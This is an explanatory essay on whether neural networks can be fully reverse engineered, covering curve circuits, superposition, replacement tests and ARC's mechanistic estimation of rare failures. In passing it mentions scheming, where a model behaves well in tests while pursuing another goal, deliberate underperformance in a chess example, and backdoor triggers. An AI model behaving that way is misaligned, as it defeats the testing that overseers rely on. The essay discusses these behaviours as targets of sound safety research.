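# Can a neural network be fully reverse engineered into an algorithm people can read, and are small models a fair test?

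## What it means to reverse engineer a neural network end to end

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers fixed by training, not on step-by-step instructions from a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out from those numbers how a trained network produces its outputs. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to describe algorithms. Nobody has done this for a large network, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can and how much results on very small networks should count.

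### Weights, activations and three kinds of network

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results (often with a constant called the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron's output is called its activation. Activations depend on the input, while the weights and biases, together called the parameters, are fixed after training. Training runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of error.

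A person can sometimes read an algorithm directly from the weights. A neuron with weights +1 and −1 on two inputs a and b computes ReLU(a − b), which equals max(a, b) − b, so adding b gives the larger of the two numbers. This gets harder when neurons are combined. On any given input, each ReLU either passes its sum through or outputs zero, and in a network built only of such neurons, each on-off pattern reduces the whole computation to one linear formula. Twenty neurons allow up to about a million patterns and a hundred allow up to about 10³⁰, so examining them one by one becomes impractical even in small networks.

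A multilayer perceptron (MLP) arranges neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of activations, called the hidden state, from step to step. In the simplest version, the new state is ReLU(A × old state + B × new input), where A and B are tables of weights that stay the same at every step.

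A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a stretch of text together. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and researchers call these lists the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, MLP blocks work on each token separately, and both add their results to these lists.

### Features, circuits and superposition

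The attempt to read algorithms off the weights of large networks began in 2018, when Chris Olah started trying to explain neurons by the weights that feed them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the results of this work at OpenAI, mostly on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It proposes two units of study, features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, such as a curve at a particular angle. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one identifiable computation.

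The clearest example from Olah and colleagues is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. The weights from an early, crude curve detector to a later, better one form a 5-by-5 grid, with one weight for each relative position in the image. The positive weights lie along a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights, so the later neuron activates when short pieces of curve appear all along the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation suppress the later neuron. Olah and colleagues tested this account by setting all the weights by hand to match it, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

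"Feature" has no settled definition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah preferred to define features as the independent units into which a network's representation decomposes. He was dissatisfied with the more obvious definition, a meaningful property that people can put into words, because it excludes any feature that people do not understand. Under his preferred definition, whether people have words for features is an open empirical question.

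Many neurons do not match a single feature. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 connections at once. Olah and colleagues also found a layer with a clean car detector, followed by a layer in which the car feature was spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. This is possible because, although a layer of n neurons has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Features stored along these directions interfere with one another slightly, but this does little harm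 as long as few of them are present at the same time.

Researchers began to dispute how common superposition is in practice in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that he and others had misread evidence he had helped to publish. He attributed the illegibility of InceptionV1's late layers to flaws in its architecture and weak tools for looking at it, and reported that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a version with ordinary later improvements. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons in language models add to the output, whereas earlier work had mostly studied what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older observation that the same neuron fires on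 unrelated inputs at different times. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons.

Even if every neuron had one plain meaning, a reader would still have far more of them to follow in a large model than in a small one. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

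### The comparison with a compiled program

Software engineers sometimes have to figure out how a program works from its binary, the machine code that a compiler produces from the source code people write. Olah compares interpretability to this task. A network's parameters correspond to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, its activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron or feature to a variable.

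The comparison answers the objection that nobody can understand a function with so many possible inputs. Ten inputs with a hundred possible values each already make 10²⁰ combinations. Reverse engineers routinely handle this by studying the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and people have often managed to understand large binaries eventually. Olah also concludes that one should expect the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a big, complicated program, and should not expect a short answer.

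Reverse engineering a neural network differs from reverse engineering a binary in at least one important way. A binary comes from source code that some person once understood, so the reverse engineer knows there is something readable to recover. Training goes directly from an objective to parameters, and Olah said in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that there was never anything like source code in between. The goal is therefore to produce something like source code for the first time, with no guarantee that a readable version exists.

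Networks also resemble compiled programs less closely in how they use memory. Processors work on bytes, so programs tend to store one thing in each location. Functions such as ReLU similarly favour one feature per neuron, but polysemantic neurons still occur. A trained network also has unexplained details that a compiled program mostly lacks. Even in the curve circuit, Olah and colleagues did not know the role of many smaller weights.

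### Partial and end-to-end explanations

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as generally having three steps: break the object into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test the hypotheses. Researchers can apply all three steps to a fragment of a network. The result is a partial explanation, such as the curve circuit or an account of why a network gave a particular answer to one prompt. An end-to-end explanation accounts for a network's whole behaviour on a stated set of inputs in terms of its internal operations. Olah and colleagues accepted that claims about circuits are much smaller in scope than claims about a whole model, but they hoped that, with enough effort, people could break the larger claims down into the smaller ones.

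An end-to-end explanation of a network must match its intermediate steps as well as its outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same answers, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. For example, a person might add two numbers by carrying digits, but Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) using a method based on Fourier transforms. An explanation in which the transformer carries digits would predict the right answers but misdescribe the computation.

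An explanation of a network should state its precision as well as the set of inputs it covers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. An explanation that leaves out the small weights may be complete for one purpose but useless for another, such as guaranteeing that some failure never happens.

"End-to-end" has a second meaning in the same literature. The essay *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training AI assistants to explain other models. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a system in which an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder given only that list predicts the model's behavior. "End-to-end" here means that the assistant is trained with a single objective running from activations to predictions. It does not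 mean that a person ends up with an account of the whole network. The hope in the essay is that the assistant will hold such an account and people will ask it questions.

### Existence, readability and cost

When people argue about end-to-end explanation, they often conflate three questions: whether a complete explanation exists, whether a person could read it, and whether finding it would be practical.

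Every neural network has a complete description in a trivial sense, because its parameters and architecture determine everything it computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know these exactly and still do not understand the system. The harder question is whether a higher-level description covers the same behaviour, and one may not exist. For example, a network that has memorised random labels may have no description much shorter than the list of labels. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, sets out a more hopeful conjecture in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). According to this No-Coincidence Principle, whenever a computation does something that would be very unlikely by rough probabilistic reasoning, there is a structural reason for it. Winer acknowledges that ARC does not yet have a single non-trivial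 example of identifying such structure that it fully understands.

Readability is a separate matter, because people can have an explanation that no one can follow. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives the example of the four-colour theorem, which computers have proved in a way that people cannot understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a network depends on it and people cannot grasp it even with help. They use the name Explanatory Optimism for the contrary hope that people can understand everything important in the network's behaviour, or most of it in the weaker form. They present this as a conjecture on which the whole field rests and offer no argument for it. A little evidence supports it. Olah and colleagues were at first baffled by neurons that turned out to respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, a useful sign of an object's edge.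 However, a simple visual pattern is only a mild test of what people can learn to understand.

Researchers also differ on whether readability is part of the goal. Bereska and Gavves want algorithms that people can understand. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or for some other practical end. A person could in principle do this with a tool that nobody can read.

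Even if a readable explanation of a network exists, finding it may take too much computation or labor. Winer takes an example from cryptography, where most researchers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no feasible analysis of the finished code reveals anything about the original algorithm beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, there might be a clean algorithm behind them that nobody could recover. This worst case is not evidence that ordinary training scrambles anything, but ARC takes it seriously enough that it plans to watch structure form during training. Reverse engineering also takes a lot of labor. Olah's group spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and said they had only scratched the surface of one vision model.

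Researchers take three main positions on these questions. Some expect explanations that people can read, others expect accurate prediction without a readable algorithm, and others think a complete explanation of a large model is out of reach.

### What sampling gives without any explanation

Running a network on random inputs and counting the correct answers gives an estimate of how often it is right. If the true accuracy is p and the number of inputs is n, the typical error (the standard deviation of the estimate) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For example, a 432-parameter network in ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a public set of tiny trained networks, is right 95.3% of the time. With 1,000 inputs, the estimate of its accuracy will typically be off by √(0.953 × 0.047/1,000) ≈ 0.0067, or about 0.7 percentage points.

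The error shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. Four thousand inputs halve it to about 0.33 points, and getting down to 0.1 points takes about 45,000. The size of the network does not appear in the formula. Sampling therefore sets a demanding standard for any explanation judged by its predictions, because it gives a decent estimate with little computing and no understanding of the network.

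Random testing does badly on rare events. Suppose a network fails on one input in a million. A test on 1,000 random inputs will show no failures 99.9% of the time, and even a test on a million inputs will miss the problem about 37% of the time. Estimating the failure rate to within 10% of its true value takes around 100 million inputs. These figures also hold only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs that matter. A mechanistic estimate, which deduces average behaviour from the network's weights and structure, does not depend on untested inputs resembling tested ones. ARC is interested in such estimates mainly because they might give the probability of a catastrophic failure that has never appeared in a sample.

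## The case for explanations that people can read

The case for reading whole networks starts from the small parts that researchers have so far read as algorithms. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy invited proposals for interpretability research, and Olah wrote the brief, *Interpretability* (2021). He asked for methods that turn a network's parameters into algorithms people can understand, and he preferred a rigorous account of one narrow part of a model to a looser account of the whole. A week later Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, replied in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021). He called his thoughts off-the-cuff and said he was no expert. But he proposed a demanding test of whether someone understands part of a network, and explained why getting good at understanding small parts might eventually be enough.

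### Small pieces first

Christiano thought the bottleneck in interpretability was that researchers almost never understood what was going on even in a small piece of a network. There were therefore hardly any good methods to scale, whereas the usual complaint was that existing methods would not scale to large models. He considered full understanding of a network a good aspiration, and expected it to depend mostly on getting very good at understanding small pieces.

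He had several reasons for leaving the problem of scale for later. He thought that, in the worst case, people could probably automate the literal steps a human takes to understand a network, efficiently enough to cover the largest models. He also expected researchers to learn something general about how networks are organised from each worked example, until they knew enough to write a scalable algorithm for understanding them. And he doubted that computing power would be the obstacle. If it were, interpretability would be one of the easiest parts of machine learning to work on, and he would expect extremely rapid progress.

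Christiano also said he would change his mind if researchers came to understand many small circuits without the work getting easier or anyone learning anything general. In 2021 there were too few examples to judge, and most of them came from the early stages of vision.

Those few examples contained some general lessons. Olah points out that features often come in families, such as curve detectors that differ only in orientation, so someone who understands one member mostly understands the rest. In early vision this can cut the work by a factor of up to 50. He compares a network organised this way to a large database, which people can understand despite its size because its entries have a structure. He gives one example from language models, a family of neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. However, nearly all his other examples come from vision models,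 and he says superposition has made such structure much harder to find in language models.

The fallback of automating the human steps has become much easier to test. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. The models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Each took about six minutes or less to write a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The two models also found the same algorithm. In the first layer, two units compute the ball's direction and four others compute where it will come down after any bounces. The second layer steers the paddle to that spot.

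This is a complete, readable explanation of a network with 20,486 weights, but the network was unusually easy to explain. Astra had written the weights itself, following a plan, and had left all but 815 of them at zero, so there was a program to recover, as there is behind a compiled binary. The same models did much worse on networks produced by ordinary training, though they could usually name the game, mostly from the layout of the first layer. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own design, Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked, including which action did what. So AI models can already reverse engineer a network when there is a clean algorithm to find, but it is unclear how often training produces one.

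Olah would prefer people to do the analysis if they can, partly because it is unclear how far to trust an AI that audits other AIs. That worry is smaller when the output is a short program, because anyone can read the program and compare its moves with the network's.

### The replacement standard

Christiano wanted researchers to understand pieces of a network "well enough that you can replace them without degrading performance". He thought that a successful replacement would be much stronger evidence than anything else people believed they knew about neural networks. The result can be written as a fraction. If A is the accuracy of the intact network, A₀ its accuracy with the piece removed, and A₁ its accuracy with a handwritten substitute in place, then

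fraction recovered = (A₁ − A₀) / (A − A₀).

A perfect substitute scores 1, and a substitute that is no better than deleting the piece scores 0.

His main example was an experiment from *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) that rebuilt InceptionV1's curve detectors by hand. In the original circuit, edge detectors in the first layers feed line detectors, lines combine into rough curves, and lines and rough curves combine into the final curve detectors. The whole circuit has about 50,000 parameters. Olah built the artificial version without looking at the original weights. He explained in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that he wrote a small Python program to fill in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. Cammarata and colleagues showed the handmade and trained neurons synthetic curves of many radii and orientations, and found that their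 responses approximately matched.

Matching the natural neurons' responses to drawn curves is a fairly easy test, because the rest of the network might depend on something the drawings leave out. The harder test was to put the handwritten neurons into InceptionV1 and have it classify photographs. Setting the natural curve neurons to zero reduced accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with the handwritten ones recovered about half of that loss.

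Christiano was enthusiastic about the experiment but had serious reservations about the result. The sample was small enough that the effect could be noise, although he doubted that all of it was. He also worried that zeroing a neuron might do much more harm than training a network without that neuron. If so, even a crude substitute could recover half the loss. Suppose someone replaced each curve neuron with its average activation, a constant that contains no information about where the curves are. If this substitute also scored 0.5, the handwritten circuit's 0.5 would be no evidence that anyone understood curve detection. A score near 1 would be much harder to get by chance, and Christiano thought it was achievable.

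He also suspected that curve detectors were among the easiest circuits to replace, and that a randomly chosen neuron would be much harder. This matters more than the noise does for whether a network can be fully reverse engineered, because a full explanation has to cover the hardest neurons too, and nobody had tried to replace those.

Some of the shortfall had obvious causes, such as the handwritten circuit working in greyscale while the original used colour. Christiano also thought the group had made the task unnecessarily hard by copying the network's architecture and setting each weight by hand. He would have accepted any efficient function of the earlier neurons, and he would have let researchers look at the original, find where their version went wrong, and revise it. He acknowledged that someone who keeps patching a program until it matches may stop understanding it, so researchers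 would have to judge honestly whether they still do.

Olah judged the curve work more favourably. He offered several possible definitions of fully reverse engineering a network. Researchers might explain what every neuron does and show that each explanation follows from those of the previous layer. They might explain every parameter. For example, the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector should be positive only at the bottom, where cars have wheels. Or they might reproduce the network by hand without consulting the original. He judged that curve circuits had "roughly" met all of these definitions, though by Christiano's standard "roughly" meant about half.

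The known set of curve neurons was also incomplete. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied a sparse autoencoder to the network's early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It revealed curve detectors that nobody had seen by looking at single neurons. Even a perfect replacement of the known curve neurons would therefore have left part of the network's curve detection unexplained. The replacement test can show that someone understands the part of the network they chose, but not that they chose everything relevant.

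### Neurons with no simple story

Curve detectors are convenient because people already have the concept of a curve. *Curve Detectors*, the group's earlier article on the same neurons, argued that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to completely reverse engineering networks, but it conceded that not every neuron is meaningful. Olah also acknowledged that his approach to fully understanding networks depended heavily on the assumption that people can understand every feature.

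Christiano instead expected many neurons to be complicated messes involving unfamiliar concepts. A person could grasp only one aspect of such a neuron at a time, and it would often make sense only alongside many other neurons. He compared these neurons to a transistor in a computer, which takes part in so many different computations that it hardly makes sense to ask which concept it stands for.

He suggested that researchers could aim to write an algorithm that they fully understood and that achieved the same loss as the network, rather than explain each neuron. Whether this is possible depends on what he called factored cognition, the question of whether people can build arbitrarily complex structures "in human-understandable ways out of human-understandable parts". Digital electronics roughly illustrates how this might work. Someone who understands a logic gate can understand an adder made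 of gates, and then a processor that uses adders, without thinking about all the gates at once.

This reply is better than it may look, because it changes what counts as readable. A person would have to be able to check any step of the explanation and how it connects to its neighbours, but nobody would have to hold the whole explanation in mind. Its weakness is that engineers design processors in layers so that people can understand them, while training isn't designed to make networks understandable. Christiano left the question open, and accepted that for difficult models researchers would have to qualify what "understand" means.

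An algorithm with the same loss might also work differently from the network. Replacing the network piece by piece reduces this problem, since each substitute has to produce output the next piece can use, but does not remove it.

Christiano had expected existing networks to be messier than the curve results suggested, and said those results might mean he was wrong for now. Several later findings also suggest that networks are less messy than he expected. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do, so researchers may not need a second network to find usable parts. Cammarata goes further and argues that a network's neurons and circuits are already its readable building blocks. When Shone and Dunlap studied how language models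 recall facts, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

This last finding is close to what Christiano hoped for, because people can read the parts even though no single neuron gives a full explanation. It does not show whether anyone can assemble such parts into an algorithm for a whole model, especially as larger models use more neurons on each token.

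### Why understanding might be worth the effort

By 2025 some researchers had moved to pragmatic interpretability, which uses partial knowledge of a network to solve a stated problem. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and said he was speaking for himself.

Gao first argues by analogy with fixing software. A programmer can add print statements, which display a value at a chosen point, and run the program again. Each run yields a few bits of information, and together they can mislead. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and inspect its state, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks understanding a network's mechanism would help in the same way when behaviour alone cannot separate two hypotheses. His example is scheming, in which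 a model behaves well during tests while pursuing some other goal, and so could answer every test question exactly as a trustworthy model would.

I think the analogy works better as an account of what understanding would be worth than as a reason to expect it.

A debugger is useful largely because the program has source code, with named variables and lines that a person wrote. Interpretability researchers can already stop a network at any step and inspect every activation, but they don't have the equivalent of source code. Whether they can produce it is in dispute.

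Gao's second argument is that understanding carries over to new systems. He expects future, more capable AI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. He compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to broken software that someone has fixed by switching settings until the fault went away, without knowing when it will return. People who know why a method works are more likely to see which changes would break it. Even incomplete understanding therefore has some value, provided that what researchers learn applies beyond the network they studied.

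### Progress on a test that every method fails

Gao also argues that the field can measure its progress without an exact definition of full understanding, and he proposes two kinds of test. In the first, researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, use the explanations to simulate the activations, and substitute the simulated activations for the real ones. If the explanations are good, the model should perform as well as before. The second checks whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour under causal scrubbing, a strict test that swaps activations the explanation treats as interchangeable.

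He then concedes that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can devise. An experiment on a small language model shows how this can happen. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) first replaced one MLP block with a transcoder, a wider substitute that has 32,768 features and activates only 32 of them on each token. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature, and a second copy used the explanations and the text to estimate how active each feature should be. When these estimates replaced the real activations, the small model's loss rose about as much as if the block's output had been set to zero, so the explanations recovered almost nothing on Christiano's scale.

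The explanations failed mainly because they were not specific enough. If a simulator wrongly marks 1% of the inactive features as active, it produces about 330 false alarms per token, ten times the number of features that are actually active. The observed rate was around 20%, or about 6,500 false alarms per token. Paulo and Belrose corrected for this by rescaling the predictions to match how often each feature is normally active, which removed many false alarms but also many correct predictions. An explanation can therefore sound right, and even be right most of the time, but still be useless as a working part of the network.

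Gao takes the zeros as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve before it exhausts its tests. He compares this to AI capabilities, where progress has been rapid even though nobody can define general intelligence precisely. His view has some merit, because a test that no method can pass is hard to fool, and researchers can learn what to fix from a failure like the one above. The explanations were single sentences from a fairly small model, so the result is weak evidence of what longer explanations from a better model could do.

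But if every method scores zero on a test, the test cannot show which is better. Gao himself says that the feedback he values has to come from weaker tests. His team has made clear progress on one of these. Using weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most of their weights at zero, it explained simple behaviours with far smaller circuits than researchers needed in 2022. However, success on a weaker test may not lead to success on the strict one. The comparison with capabilities is also imperfect, because humans had already shown that general intelligence was possible. No one has yet shown that a large trained network has a complete explanation that people can read, and we would see scores of zero whether the methods were immature or no such explanation existed.

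Movement away from zero would help separate these possibilities. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in a language model can be described concisely, and that the descriptions predict how the neurons fire. This is close to Gao's test of features and looks like an advance on the one-sentence explanations of 2025. But predicting activations is still easier than replacing them, because small error rates add up over thousands of neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but notes that the field also aimed to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations, where a description that fits ordinary text may no longer hold.

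Gao proposes first building a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, then using what researchers learn to attempt GPT-2. He accepts that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible", but defends the attempt as a big risk with a large potential benefit. Critics reply that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, however good the tools become.

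## The case for accurate prediction without a readable algorithm

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a full explanation of a large network, though it accepts that no person will ever follow one. *Competing with sampling*, ARC's account of its research in 2025, contrasts this goal of "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers seek. The explanation would be a file in some formal language, perhaps as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. A program would use the file to calculate how the network behaves on average over some set of inputs, including how often it does something disastrous.

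In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) admits that "explanation" may be a poor word for a string of bits that nobody has to understand. The string counts as an explanation only because a program can use it to deduce what the network will do. ARC dropped the requirement that people understand the explanation mainly for safety reasons. In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman (2025) doubts we can safely assume that people will understand the structures that matter for safety. A method that finds only readable structures would miss any that people can't understand.

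Christiano, whose 2021 test asked for substitutes that people understand, returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In the discussion under his announcement, Christiano (2026), *Returning to ARC*, someone asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like. He answered that it should predict how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing the games out. It would not help anyone explain the rules of chess. If the program sometimes chose to play badly, the predicted chance of winning would be lower in those games, but the word "trying" would never appear in any output. ARC's approach gives people answers to the precise questions they think to ask, but it gives up the chance to discover things they never thought to ask about, as someone reading a program's code can.

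### Three rare events

ARC wants these predictions so that developers can use them in training. It imagines a detector that classifies a network's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. Developers would search for kinds of input that trigger the detector and train the network to trigger it less often. Each round needs an estimate of how often the detector is triggered, and if catastrophes are rare, an estimate from sampling will nearly always be zero.

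Suppose the detector fires only when three independent conditions hold together, and each holds on one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one. Someone who has worked out this structure can estimate each condition's probability separately from about a million runs and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million runs in total. Even a hundred times as many runs, for a more precise estimate, would be less than a billionth of what sampling needs.

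The calculation is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If a hidden trigger, present in one input in ten billion, made all three hold at once, the true rate would be about 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred million times the estimate. A sample of 3 million runs would almost certainly not include the trigger, so the observed frequencies would look the same with or without it. The evidence for independence has to come from the network's internals.

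### What makes an estimate mechanistic

The three-event estimate is only partly mechanistic, because multiplying the probabilities uses the structure but each probability still comes from sampling. ARC's working rule is stricter and, in Mike Winer's version, forbids assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The rule covers the network's parts as well as its outputs, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples does not justify assuming that they are correlated in general. Hilton describes mechanistic estimation as deductive and sampling as inductive. When a sampled output is large, estimating by sampling means assuming that the same cause operates elsewhere, without finding out what it is.

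Winer illustrates the rule by asking what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. If each number gets a score of +1 for an even count and −1 for an odd count, the fraction with an even count is (1 + S)/2, where S is the average score.

Both methods check the scores of m numbers and add them up. The sampling estimate then divides the total by m, while the mechanistic estimate divides it by 2³⁰. The mechanistic estimate assumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. Under those assumptions, the best guess for each unchecked score is zero, so only the checked scores contribute to the total.

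Suppose that 520 of 1,000 checked numbers have an even count and 480 an odd one, so the scores add up to 40. Sampling gives S = 40/1,000 = 0.04, or 52% even. The mechanistic estimate is 40/2³⁰, about 0.00000004, or almost exactly 50% even. If the scores behave like fair coin tosses, the total over all 2³⁰ numbers will be around 2¹⁵, or 33,000, and the true S will be around 0.00003. The typical error of sampling with 1,000 numbers is 0.03, a thousand times larger. The mechanistic estimate comes almost entirely from its assumptions, since the checked numbers barely change it.

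Mathematicians proved the first assumption long ago. The second was unproven when Winer wrote in June 2026, but he noted that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, then a conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis that November, working with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis implies that the total of the scores grows hardly faster than a total of coin tosses would, as the estimate requires.

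The 1,000 numbers may be chosen at random, because Winer allows randomness in deciding what to examine as long as nobody treats those cases as representative.

The rule can also make an estimate much worse. Suppose a program estimates from a crude argument that a network's average output is zero, then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, practically zero, because nothing yet links those 100 inputs to the others. If the network always outputs 1, sampling is right and the mechanistic estimate is far too low. ARC accepts this because it believes that a short explanation would then exist, and that a program given the explanation would return 1. The accuracy of the approach therefore depends on which explanations are available to the program.

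ARC acknowledges that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. According to Hilton, ARC's researchers can confidently classify most methods as mechanistic or not, but they cannot yet state the definition precisely enough for anyone else to check.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling, given the right explanation. Its first version runs as follows:

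1. For every network architecture there is an estimator, a program that estimates a network's average output.
2. For every setting of the weights there is an explanation, whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the number of weights.
3. Given the weights, the explanation and a budget of n runs, the estimator takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network n times.
4. Its squared error is at most σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the network's output over random inputs. This is the average squared error of a sampling estimate from n runs.
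5. The estimator is mechanistic.

Sampling itself meets the first four conditions if its error is averaged over many attempts. The conjecture therefore adds something new only through its fifth condition, which contains the undefined word.

The estimator already has the weights, so an explanation helps only if it contains something that would take too long to work out from them. Hilton's example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes what a network does. Finding a backdoor may be infeasible, but once someone points it out, the estimator can take it into account.

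*Competing with sampling* uses a small example to show why the conjecture might be true. A circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A crude calculation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. A mechanistic estimator has to find a reason for the difference, and ARC considers two possibilities.

Parts of a circuit may share inputs. For example, a circuit might output 1 when "a and b" and "b and c" are both true. Treating the two halves as independent gives a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the right answer is 1/8 because b appears in both. An explanation that identifies the shared input lets us correct the estimate without running the circuit.

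Alternatively, only the first 10 bits may matter, and the circuit may output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no deeper reason. The explanation then needs only the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can check all 1,024 cases.

The second case also shows why ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates match sampling. If there is time for only 512 runs, the estimator checks half the combinations and counts the rest as 50/50. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling, which is a modest improvement. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks because they contain much more structure.

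This first version has a serious flaw, because the explanation could contain the network's average output and the estimator could copy it. The estimator would then be fast and perfectly accurate but require no understanding of the network.

ARC repairs this by splitting the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must give the average output over x for a context chosen at random, and the explanation has to serve for every context. In the chess example, c could be the starting position and x the random choices made during play. The fourth condition becomes:

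average over c of (estimate for c − true average for c)² ≤ (average over c of σ²(c)) / n,

where σ²(c) is the variance of the output over x in context c. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, so even an explanation with a trillion numbers has no room for a list of answers. Writing down one overall average does not help either when the answer differs from context to context.

The repaired principle requires the estimator to be accurate only on average over contexts. ARC says it cannot require accuracy in every context, because a context could encode an arbitrary computer program, and the estimator would then have to predict the worst possible program with no help from the explanation. An estimator could therefore satisfy the condition and still be badly wrong in a few rare contexts, which may be the ones that matter for safety. Christiano answers that a very specific question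 may need some extra explanation, roughly as long as the question.

The estimator also doesn't have to check that its explanation is true. ARC would rely on building the explanation alongside the network during training, which it hopes would take no more compute than the training itself. People could test estimates for common events by sampling, but not estimates for an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. For those, they would have to trust the method because it had worked on questions whose answers they could check.

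### Why expect explanations to exist?

ARC's main reason to expect such explanations is the no-coincidence principle, which Neyman traces to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If 11% of the decimal digits of π turned out to be 3s, instead of the expected 10%, most mathematicians would be sure that something explained the excess, even if nobody could prove it. The principle differs from ordinary induction, by which an excess of 3s in the first million digits would be expected to continue. The principle implies only that the excess has a reason, which might or might not apply to later digits.

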